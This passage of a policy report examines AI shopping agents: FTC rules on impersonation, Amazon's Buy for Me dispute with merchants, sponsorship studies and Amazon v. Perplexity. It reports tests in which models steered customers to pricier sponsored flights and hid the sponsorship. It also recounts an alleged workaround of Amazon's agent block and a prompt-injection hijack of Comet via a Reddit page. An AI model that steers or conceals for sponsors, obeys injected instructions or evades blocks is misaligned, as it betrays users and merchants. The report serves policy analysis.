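On September 24, 2026, the FTC returned to the role of intermediaries, asking for comments on whether to act against platforms whose ad optimisation may promote impersonation scams (Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026)). MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) reports that the FTC complained that platforms profit from this optimisation whether or not the advertisers are legitimate. The FTC had not proposed specific wording when it opened the comment period, which ended on November 30.

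Several bills in Congress would go further, but as of August none had advanced beyond introduction, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The SCAM Act would require platforms to verify advertisers' identities. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would prohibit digitally impersonating an individual with intent to defraud, even if the individual is imaginary, so it could cover Emma. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner formally introduced in July, would direct the FTC to register agent providers and a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify agents, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

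### Which safeguards work against which imitation

| What the fraudster imitates | Most useful safeguard now | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A known company's agent | A signed request that the shop checks against a registry | The genuine agent doesn't sign, or the shop doesn't check |
| A known shop | An address from a source the fraudster doesn't control | The agent follows an advertisement without comparing addresses |
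| A known company's connector | A link from the company's own website | The company publishes no connector, so users look elsewhere |
| A company as principal | A delegation credential tied to the company's registration | The company is a shell |
| Dana as principal | A mandate signed on her own device | The shop accepts orders without one |
| A known person's voice | A call back to a number already on file | The buyer has never dealt with that person |

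All of these safeguards compare a claim with something genuine, so they don't work against a fraudster who imitates nobody. A criminal can register a new web address, open a shop under an invented name, and sign its checkout with a valid key. The shop's identity claims are all true, but it never sends the coat. Sites like this fooled the agents most often in the table of test results. A payment reversal may return Dana's money afterwards. Checking for a trading history would help her agent beforehand, but an honest new shop doesn't have one either.

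Invented endorsers are hard to catch for the same reason. An agent could check a claimed Michelin listing with Michelin, but if the same fraudster made up both the expert and the journal used to vouch for her, there is no genuine record to check. When a private seller might be invented, an identity wallet could at least show that a real person is behind the advertisement. Private sellers don't have to offer that proof, so a buyer's agent would have to ask for it and be willing to abandon the purchase without it.

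## How can people tell whether an agent is tied to a platform or advertiser?

Checks against impersonation can't tell Dana whether a genuine shop paid for her genuine agent's recommendation, because nobody has pretended to be anyone else.

### Four kinds of tie

Some agents belong to the marketplace where they shop. In May 2026 Amazon combined its shopping tools into one agent, Alexa for Shopping, which bases its recommendations on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio data. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. Shoppers can at least tell who owns the agent from its name, just as they can tell who owns Sparky, the assistant inside Walmart's app, from the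 name of the app. Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't, Owens and Law (2026) report in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. The figure doesn't prove that Sparky persuades anyone to spend more, since people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it.

Other agents earn a commission, such as the fee Meta plans to charge on sales through Muse. Dana would find this fee harder to notice than Amazon's ownership of Alexa, because she would never see the contract between Meta and the shop that includes it.

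General chatbots also carry advertising. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, reportedly reaching about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. The marketing firm Goodie says that ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer and that OpenAI's head of ad sales lists "answer independence" among the company's principles. Placing ads below the answer makes them easy to recognise but doesn't let users check whether advertisers also influence the answer.

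Finally, an agent's provider may also work for the seller. SellerBites' *Amazon just handed its AI shopping engine to every retailer on earth* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business announced on May 27, 2026, that other retailers could buy the technology behind Alexa for Shopping. If the coat shop bought it and Dana shopped with Alexa, Amazon would supply the software on both sides of the sale. Amazon would then have two customers who want different prices, even if nobody had paid for a recommendation.

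### How Buy for Me works

Amazon is also the company in the best-documented dispute about an agent's ties. In April 2025 it introduced Buy for Me, an agent that buys products Amazon doesn't stock from other shops' websites. It is part of Shop Direct, which shows those products in Amazon's search results. In its launch announcement, Amazon described the steps:

1. A customer searches in the Amazon app, which lists other shops' products in a separate section headed "Shop brand sites directly".
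2. The customer taps a product and sees a page in the app that looks much like the page for something Amazon sells.
3. The customer taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, taxes, shipping and payment method on an Amazon checkout page.
4. Amazon's agent, which runs on its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, goes to the shop's website and completes the checkout with the customer's name, address and payment details.
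5. The shop sends the parcel and deals with any returns or complaints.

Amazon wrote that brands "have the choice if they want to participate". In practice, Amazon built listings from public information on shops' websites, and shops that objected had to email the company to leave.

### Orders at shops that had never joined

Angie Chua runs Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand, and has avoided selling on Amazon since founding the brand in 2016. In late December 2025 she noticed odd orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon", many for products that she no longer sold or had run out of. One of her vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a photo of pants, which she has never sold. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that 'Buy For Me' is featuring their products* (2026) describes her case and those of four other merchants who hadn't given permission for their products to be featured.

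Amanda Stewart, who owns the children's clothing company Mochi Kids, found about 4,000 of her products on Amazon. She had received around 16 orders since November and had shipped some of them before realising where they came from. The artist Sammy Gorin bought one of her own products through Buy for Me at a password-protected wholesale price. Her wholesale prices are for retailers who have shown they are exempt from sales tax, so she worried that she could owe tax if ordinary shoppers paid them.

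Sarah Burzio, who also sells stationery, told Bloomberg Law that she didn't worry about the strange addresses at first because "we were getting customers" (*Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent*, 2026). Then people complained that their orders didn't match Amazon's listings.

Online posts that Morton collected in *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* suggest that customer service also suffered. One merchant had eight orders, and half of the customers phoned to ask for tracking details, apparently because the shop's shipping emails didn't reach them. Another wrote that Amazon had listed products at a markup, and that customers had reversed the card payment on 28% of about a dozen orders. Those three or four orders came from one anonymous shop, so they can't show how common the problem was. The reported markup conflicts with Amazon's guidance, which told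 merchants that shops control their own prices.

Estimates of how many shops were affected come from Chua. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026) reports that her survey drew 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and that more than 180 small businesses contacted her. They found her through a viral video, so the numbers show that the problem was widespread but don't measure what share of listed shops minded.

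Amazon replied that it was testing the programmes, had received positive feedback, and promptly removed any business that opted out by email. Chua said fragments of her listings, with jumbled titles and descriptions, stayed up after Amazon told her they were gone.

The number of products customers could buy through Buy for Me grew from more than 500,000 in January 2026 to tens of millions by March, when Shop Direct as a whole listed over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants. The main change came on March 11, according to PPC Land's *Amazon opens Shop Direct to third party feeds* (2026), when merchants who wanted to take part became able to send Amazon live data on prices and stock. This should prevent orders for discontinued products. Amazon also said that it clearly displays the name of each shop. Merchants who didn't want to take part still had to opt out.

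According to *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026), by November Amazon had added a free online workspace for merchants and was reporting hundreds of millions of products from other stores. The terms give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and adapt merchants' catalogue data. In January a lawyer looked for shops affected by Buy for Me, but no merchant appears to have sued Amazon over it by early December.

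### What the email address revealed

Shops could tell from the "buyforme.amazon" address which company had placed the order, and one merchant used the address to block such orders automatically. The order form also contained the customer's name and postal address, so shops knew both who provided the agent and whom it was acting for. That is more than they usually learn about an agent's order.

But shops still couldn't tell from the address what the customer had seen on Amazon, what price Amazon had shown, or whether Amazon earned anything from the sale. SiliconANGLE reports that Amazon takes no commission on these purchases, but a shop would have had to look that up, and Amazon could start charging one without changing the address. Chua felt that Amazon had turned shops like hers into its "drop shippers", suppliers that send out goods another company has sold. But Amazon says that the agent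 buys on the customer's behalf and that Amazon isn't the seller.

Amazon labelled the products as coming from other brands, but several merchants thought that shoppers used to Amazon's pages would still take the shops for Amazon sellers. At least one business made this mistake. An independent brand that forbids sales of its goods on Amazon found them there and contacted Mochi Kids, which stocks them, and Stewart had to explain that she hadn't listed them. Trademark law covers this kind of confusion about affiliation, and here the confusion threatened a contract. A line on each listing such as "This shop has no agreement with Amazon" would have prevented much of it.

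### What models do when someone sponsors them

Buy for Me shows that people can misread a platform's role even when the platform's name is visible. Researchers have also tested whether models act on a financial interest and whether they mention it. The largest of these tests, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026; not the Wu and Liu who studied scam websites), gave 23 models the job of assistant on a flight-booking site. The models were told that the site would like to sell flights from certain sponsoring airlines, but they weren't ordered to favor them. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had two to choose from, and the sponsored one was nearly twice as expensive.

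Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias for or against an airline couldn't distort the results. The models recommended the expensive flight to customers who seemed well off in 64% of trials, and to those who seemed poor in 49%.

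In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Models often brought up the sponsored one anyway. When they did, they failed to make the sponsorship clear in 65% of cases on average.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight (first test) | Hid the sponsorship after mentioning the flight (second test) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
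| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Among these five models, the one that favoured the sponsor most also disclosed the sponsorship most often, and the one that favoured it least almost never did. Disclosure is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is loyal to the customer. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact rates matter less than how much they vary. None of the models appeared to lie about a flight's price, duration or stops, so a customer who checked all these details would have found nothing wrong.

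Telling a model to be loyal didn't reliably work either. When told to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently in over 90% of trials.

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests with 100 trials per model on 12 models, ten of them open models that anyone can download. Those ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The replication also shows that disclosure is hard to measure. The researchers had three AI models judge whether each of the same 1,000 replies from the second test hid a sponsorship. One judge found this in 5% of the replies, and the other two in 33% and 34%. A provider could therefore report a higher disclosure rate for its agent by choosing a lenient judge.

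The size of the commission made little difference in another of their tests, on the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. If newer models behave similarly, learning that an agent earns only a 1% commission shouldn't reassure a shopper much.

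Maier and colleagues found a simple defence. They asked the models to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models, and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. The paper's title attributes the drop to the table, but the request also included an instruction to decide by price, which worked almost as well without a table (2.4%). Choosing by price suits flights on similar schedules. Dana could use the same request, although the cheapest acceptable coat may not be the one she would like best, and a table doesn't help if the agent leaves out shops that don't pay.

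A user is unlikely to notice an agent's tie to a platform or advertiser from the general quality of its answers. In an early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to include advertising lowered their scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

### When an agent serves two sides

Suppose the shop gives Sam, the friend who bought Dana's coat, $10 for bringing it her order. Under the Restatement, a human agent like Sam owes Dana a duty of loyalty, so he must act for her benefit in everything connected with the task. He may not accept payment from the shop, or act for it, without her consent. Her consent counts only if he acts in good faith, tells her the facts that would reasonably affect her judgment, and gets her consent for a particular transaction or a specific type of transaction. A sentence about "commercial partners" on page 30 of an app's terms would probably not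 meet this standard.

An agent who represents both buyer and seller is a dual agent and needs informed consent from both. Owens and Law write that a real estate agent can't represent both sides because one wants the highest price and the other the lowest, but many American states allow it if both sides consent. Consent doesn't remove the conflict, since a dual agent still can't bargain hard for either side.

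It is doubtful that Meta or Amazon owes shoppers this duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree with DeMott that software is only an instrument, so it can't owe the duty itself. They also think courts are unlikely to impose it on the companies behind the software, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and users don't control a provider. But they accept that a company that purports to transact on a user's behalf is in a similar position to a traditional agent. Amazon describes Buy for Me in almost those words, so a customer whom it steered to a worse deal could argue that Amazon owed them the duty, though no court has accepted that argument yet.

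American consumer law is more useful for now. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive practices, call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement, unless the audience already expects them. People expect Walmart's assistant, Sparky, to recommend things that Walmart sells, so it needn't disclose that connection, but few would expect Muse to earn a fee from only one of two coat shops. Wu and colleagues note that the FTC has also objected to rankings that look objective but depend on what the listed companies pay. An agent's list of "best coats" could easily be such a ranking. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should in theory apply to agents, but they are unsure how regulators will enforce them, especially when an agent buys something without showing the user a recommendation.

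It is also unclear where a label should go. Conventional labels mark separate advertisements, but *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that an assistant may have none to mark, because a sponsor can affect which products it mentions and how it describes their rivals, all in the same voice. *Position* (2026) proposes labeling the answer itself whenever its sources have a commercial tie. Clear signals, such as an affiliate code in a link or a sponsorship tag in a web page, would trigger the label. These signals would reveal that a fashion blog earns money from the coat it praises, but probably not that the coat shop pays a fee directly to the agent's provider.

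### Whether a label helps the person who reads it

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested labels on 2,012 frequent ebook readers. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had promoted. The last column gives the average share of correct guesses, counting participants who reported no bias as zero.

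| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot placed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

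Sales of sponsored books were 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels together, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The true effect could range from a drop of about 12 points to a very small increase. Even with a 12-point drop, the chatbot would sell about twice as many sponsored books as the search page. Labels helped people recognise the promotion, but many who recognised it took the sponsored book anyway or had no reason to mind.

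That last possibility matters because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. The researchers had picked them at random, and participants didn't pay for their choice, though they could swap it for $1. A label might have a larger effect on someone about to pay double for a flight. Participants showed some sign of caring about the influence itself. When the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share of participants who preferred their book to the dollar fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. It fell as much among those who had seen the labels all along, so the labels hadn't really made the influence clear.

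### The case for a duty of loyalty

Results like these support the main argument of the Stanford brief, that disclosure is worthwhile but not enough. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that it works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike what they learn. Users of an agent are worse placed than readers of an advertisement because they may never see the options that the agent rejected. The brief therefore asks Congress to make the companies that develop and deploy agents fiduciaries, meaning people with a legal duty to put someone else's interests first, as lawyers must for their clients. They would have four obligations:

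1. Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. Don't let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

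The second obligation goes furthest beyond existing disclosure rules. Meta could charge shops a fee and announce it, but it would still break the rule if Muse sent Dana to a $200 coat because of the fee when an identical one cost $180 elsewhere. The third would affect Amazon, which could learn from Buy for Me what its customers buy from competing shops. It would need their consent before using that knowledge for its own business. (The AI AGENT Act contains a related ban on agents that benefit at the user's expense.)

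The duty would apply only while an agent uses authority the user has delegated, and only to that task. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from the federal law on pension plans, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent it performs certain functions. They would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where companies already have to reconcile duties to patients and clients with duties to shareholders. Starting there makes the proposal easier to defend, but the duty might not cover shopping agents, including the brief's main example from Amazon, until later.

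Companies may object that AI models are too complex for anyone to specify or guarantee loyal behaviour. Owens and Law, who also want fiduciary duties, reply that if a company can't ensure that its agent acts in good faith, that is a reason not to release it. This is a fair answer to a company that takes money from sellers and then claims not to know the effect, but it is too harsh on one that takes no such money and whose agent sometimes chooses badly. The law treats a human agent's careless mistake differently from a secret commission.

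A harder problem is deciding what loyalty requires. Owens and Law would have an agent find the cheapest flight that fits the traveller's criteria. But Dana might be happy to pay $15 more at a shop with easier returns and never have told her agent. Stocker and Lehr (2025) discuss this difficulty as economists in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. They call developers, advertisers and others who secretly influence an agent "shadow principals", and argue that identifying them solves only part of the problem. An agent with no shadow principals can still serve its user badly, because people's needs differ and change. A duty not to favour those who pay would deal with the affiliation problem, and is much easier to define than a duty to find the best coat.

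The duty could also make agents more expensive. Models cost a lot to run, and advertising and sales fees are an obvious way to pay for them, as Salvi and colleagues note. If providers couldn't let those fees influence recommendations, sellers would pay less, and some free agents might start charging. Whether Dana would be worse off depends on how much steering costs her. A $5 monthly charge would be cheaper than one unnecessary $90 markup a year, but it would cost more than steering does for someone who shops rarely or always asks for the lowest price.

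Enforcement would need more than lawsuits by users. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users seldom notice a breach and usually lose too little to sue, so they also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. A more direct method is the test suggested for a loyalty seal, which changes only who pays, as Wu and colleagues did with the airlines. An outsider can't run this test on Muse or Alexa because only the provider knows which sellers pay and can change what the agent is told about them. A regulator would need the power to run the test on providers' systems or make providers run it.

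## May a platform require agents to identify themselves?

Regulators can't yet run such tests, but platforms already claim the power to make other companies' agents identify themselves and to turn them away. In the United States, a platform can require identification in its terms of use and block agents that don't comply. It is less clear whether the platform can also sue the company behind the agent, and Amazon and Perplexity have been disputing this since November 2025.

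### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is Perplexity's web browser. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose Dana uses it to look for a navy coat on Amazon. Going by the description in Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, this is what happens:

1. Her browser, logged in to her Amazon account, requests a page and displays it.
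2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on the second coat.
4. Her browser carries out the click, and Amazon sends the next page.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Amazon sees Dana's login and a user-agent string that names Google Chrome.

### From a request to an injunction

Amazon had objected to Perplexity's shopping agents before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) wrote that an earlier Perplexity service had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

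Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025 and told Perplexity that its Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. Kaba wrote that a new version of Comet got around the block within 24 hours. This is one side's account, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

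Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on November 4, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Amazon accused Perplexity of posing as a human customer and argued that the trespass was just as unlawful when done with "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's demand letter bullying.

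On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply until the case is decided. She thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the agent's access, even if its customers had. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). She delayed the ban for a week, and it never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

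### Who "accesses" Amazon

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction altogether on August 4, 2026. The federal act applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation, and the three judges held that this was probably the user and not Perplexity. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which the judges call the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Californian claim failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly but still applies to the person who causes it.

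Calling the Assistant a tool fits DeMott's view of software in agency law, but it doesn't settle the case, because the act counts companies as persons and a company can use a tool. Perplexity had a stronger defence because every request to Amazon came from the customer's computer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable whose own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users of such browsers into criminals, and courts are supposed to resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

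At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer had argued that if you cut the connection to Perplexity, "everything stops", so the user can't be the only one accessing the store. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the engineer's blog Educated Guesswork, responds that this is only a result of how Perplexity happened to build the product. Perplexity could put a less powerful model on Dana's laptop, and the agent would keep shopping without a connection to Perplexity. The post also gives an example that helps Amazon. A company could send commands through her browser that had nothing to do with her instructions, and the traffic would still come from her computer. The court's test is easy to apply, but it does little to show who made the decisions.

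Two groups of organisations filed briefs supporting Perplexity. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), joined by Mozilla and three others, explained how the browser works, and the judges relied on it for their technical account. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalism and research. Reporters and academics often study platforms with automated tools that the platforms' terms prohibit, so the definition of hacking affects them. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

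The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges considered this abstract, and Amazon's security concerns didn't convince them (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

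The ruling helps Muse much less because Muse browses from a computer in Meta's cloud, so its requests to a shop come from Meta and not from Dana's laptop. Ropes & Gray and Cooley both warn that an agent whose provider contacts a website directly could still break the hacking laws.

### What is left of the lawsuit

Because the appeal concerned only a preliminary order, the Ninth Circuit didn't dismiss the hacking claims. It sent the case back to Judge Chesney's court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The appeals court's ruling depended on how Comet's traffic travels, so Amazon could also revive the hacking claims if it can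 show that the court misunderstood this. Judge Chesney appears not to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December.

The judges left other claims open. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray list breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's belongings, here Amazon's servers) as possible claims. Trespass looks hard to prove in California, whose Supreme Court has required some harm to the computers or how they work, because an agent that opens a few pages to buy a coat burdens the servers about as much as Dana would.

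### Whom a platform's terms bind

A contract claim needs a contract, and it matters who agreed to it.

| Terms | What they demand of agents | Who has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Conditions of Use | Agents must identify themselves | Customers |
| Amazon's Agent Policy for sellers, since March 2026 | Agents must identify themselves as automated and stop when Amazon asks | Sellers, for the tools they use to run their accounts |
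| eBay's user agreement, since February 2026 | No agents that buy for users without eBay's permission | eBay's buyers and sellers |

The Agent Policy is the easiest of these to enforce. Sellers whose repricing software hides what it is risk losing their accounts, and perhaps most of their income, so they have a strong reason to choose tools that comply. eBay's terms go further than requiring identification, since an agent that identifies itself still needs permission.

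Dana agreed to Amazon's Conditions of Use, so she is the one in breach if her agent hides its identity, even though she can't see or change the user-agent string it sends. Amazon could close her account but would struggle to show that her coat purchase cost it anything. Commenting on McCarthy's post, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity isn't liable. He worries that people could unintentionally get into serious legal trouble if they had to check whether they had permission to visit every service.

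Perplexity, unlike Dana, decides what Comet tells Amazon, but it isn't bound by Amazon's terms just because its users are. Amazon could argue that Perplexity accepted the terms itself when it ran those Amazon accounts in 2024, or that it broke its promise to stay out until they had a deal. Amazon could also try to show that Perplexity wrongfully induced customers to break their contracts.

Earlier cases suggest that such claims can succeed. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the hacking act against hiQ, a company that collected public profiles. It later won on its user agreement, which hiQ had broken by scraping and using fake profiles, and obtained $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray. hiQ broke the terms itself, so Goldman's example of RMG is closer to Comet. As he reads the unclear facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software and helped them avoid blocks.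 Ticketmaster won against RMG in 2007 on several legal theories.

### The case for requiring a name

Security is Amazon's best argument. The browser company Brave showed that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could take over Comet when a user asked it to summarise the page. The attacker could then get into the user's Perplexity account and extract email from Gmail. A hijacked agent that is logged in to Amazon could order goods for a criminal. Identification wouldn't prevent this attack, but if researchers found such a flaw in Comet, Amazon could start asking for extra confirmation on Comet's orders the same day, without troubling Chrome users.

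Educated Guesswork replies that ordinary browsers also have flaws that let attackers act as the user, and shops don't sue browser makers over them. This weakens Amazon's case for blocking Comet, but Amazon's reasons for wanting to know when Comet is on its site still stand.

Identifying agents would also make fraud checks and advertising data more accurate. An account that opens forty pages in a minute looks stolen, so if Dana's agent identified itself, she could avoid being locked out. Advertisers on Amazon pay for clicks, hoping that a person will see the product. Suppose a coat maker pays $1 a click and 100 of its 1,000 clicks come from agents comparing prices. If those agents look like people using Chrome, Amazon can't easily tell the coat maker which clicks came from agents or refund the $100.

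When Amazon blocked Muse in September, its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that applications which buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants (Constantin). The principle is reasonable, but Amazon didn't follow the part about respecting businesses' decisions with Buy for Me, which listed shops until they objected.

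### The case for the user's choice of helper

CX Dive reports that when Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, Perplexity replied that Amazon was denying people the right to hire help. If Dana sent Sam to a department store, the store wouldn't normally ask whose money he was spending. Dana has an Amazon account, her agent does only what she could do herself, and Amazon gets paid.

The Chrome disguise is also less damning than it sounds, because websites often treat unfamiliar browsers badly and browser makers have long borrowed each other's names in response. Chrome's own string mentions Mozilla and Safari, and Educated Guesswork notes that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave mostly present themselves as Chrome. Perplexity's conduct after August 2025 is harder to defend, if Amazon's account is right. By then Amazon had asked for the agent to identify itself and had put up a block, and a wish to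 display pages properly can't explain changing the software within a day to get past it.

Perplexity's strongest point is about what Amazon would do once an agent identified itself. Amazon earns money from sponsored listings and has its own shopping agent. An outside agent can skip those listings and rank coats by what Dana wants. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's letter partly supports this. Besides raising security concerns, Amazon complains in it that Comet's users miss the "carefully curated" shopping experience, an objection that applies to any outside agent, however safe and open.

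The same logic would apply beyond AI. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a website whose terms forbid ad blockers. If the site could require every browser to report whether it blocks ads, and sue the makers of browsers that didn't, visitors would lose the freedom they now have to block ads.

### Why an agent would hide its name

These two arguments get in each other's way. Amazon wants names partly so that it can refuse some agents, and an agent that expects refusal does better without a name. A small calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let *b* be the chance that the platform blocks an agent that names itself, *d* the chance that it catches one that doesn't, *V* what the provider earns from a completed purchase, and *L* the penalty for getting caught, on top of the lost sale. Naming itself pays at least as well as hiding when

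b ≤ d × (1 + L/V)

Say the provider earns $5 a purchase. The table shows how large the penalty must be before honesty pays.

| Share of named agents that the platform blocks | It catches 20% of hidden agents | It catches 90% of hidden agents |
|---|---|---|
| All | $20.00 | $0.56 |
| Half | $7.50 | No penalty needed |
| One in ten | No penalty needed | No penalty needed |

The numbers are invented, and the real penalty is larger because a platform that catches an agent will usually block its later visits too. Still, if a platform turns away every agent that identifies itself, it can get agents to do so only by catching nearly all those that don't, or by having the law punish them heavily. Neither is necessary if the platform admits most agents that identify themselves.

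Comet belongs in the left-hand column. It runs in the user's own browser, where shops have the most trouble detecting agents, and the August ruling removed the heaviest penalty for now. Muse is probably closer to the right-hand column. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself, but still detected it within two weeks of its launch. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that users saw a pop-up saying an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms Amazon's customers had agreed to. This gives providers an awkward incentive, because the design that is safest under the hacking laws also gives shops the least information.

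Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well as Meta's (TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026)), even though Google and OpenAI were open about identifying their agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests, which makes it the easiest of these agents to block.

### A name in exchange for access

A law could break this link by requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting the reasons for which a platform may then refuse them. Senator Mark Warner (2026) proposes roughly this exchange in the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. His June draft would give users of large platforms the right to choose an outside agent to shop and manage their accounts for them. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The right would apply at Amazon but not at the small coat shop, which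 could still refuse any agent.

The agent's side of the exchange has three parts:

- **Registration.** The provider must register with the FTC before its agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC may let providers vouch for themselves at first, but it or a certifier must evaluate each registration within 180 days.
- **Verifiable requests.** The FTC must write rules so that a platform can check that a request really is on a user's behalf, and so that the user can easily withdraw permission. A federal standards agency would choose or develop the technical formats.
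- **Duties to the user.** The agent may not benefit at the user's expense or use her data for advertising, and it must act with the care of a prudent person. It must also keep records that she can see. No terms of service can waive these duties.

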